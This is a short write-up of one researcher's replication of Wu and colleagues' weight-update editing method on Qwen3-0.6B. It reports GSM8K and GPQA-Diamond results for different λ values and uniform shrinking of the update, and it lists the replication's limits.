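Altaf tried the edit on Qwen3-0.6B. The effective rank of ΔW is so high that the edit left 83% of the directions, which hold 98.9% of the energy, at full strength. On GSM8K, λ = 0.2 did not change accuracy (95% interval −0.8 to +0.8 points), and λ = 0.5 raised it by 0.7 points (interval about 0 to 1.6). On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy changed by less than a point at each λ that Wu and colleagues had searched. Those intervals were about three points either way, which rules out the original paper's five-point gain under Altaf's settings.

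Altaf also shrank the whole update evenly, to about 75% of its original size. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points and the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 2.7 points. A cutoff by effective rank isn't needed to get these benefits, and on GSM8K it did worse than this simpler method. But shrinking the update doesn't reliably help either. It appeared to lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by about three points, and Wu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B got worse quickly when they scaled its update below 95% of its original size.

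The replication covers only one of the seven models. Altaf used different prompts and answer extraction, and limited answers to 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192, although doubling the limit made no clear difference. GSM8K wasn't among the original benchmarks. Altaf also didn't test the mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, which Wu and colleagues used for their test with hundreds of attempts. The GPQA-Diamond results can't exclude a gain of one to three points, and the average gain Wu and colleagues found at λ = 0.2 was smaller than that. Llama-3.1-8B would be a better model for a second attempt, because its score on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, rose from 75.7% to 82.4%, the largest improvement in Wu and colleagues' main results.
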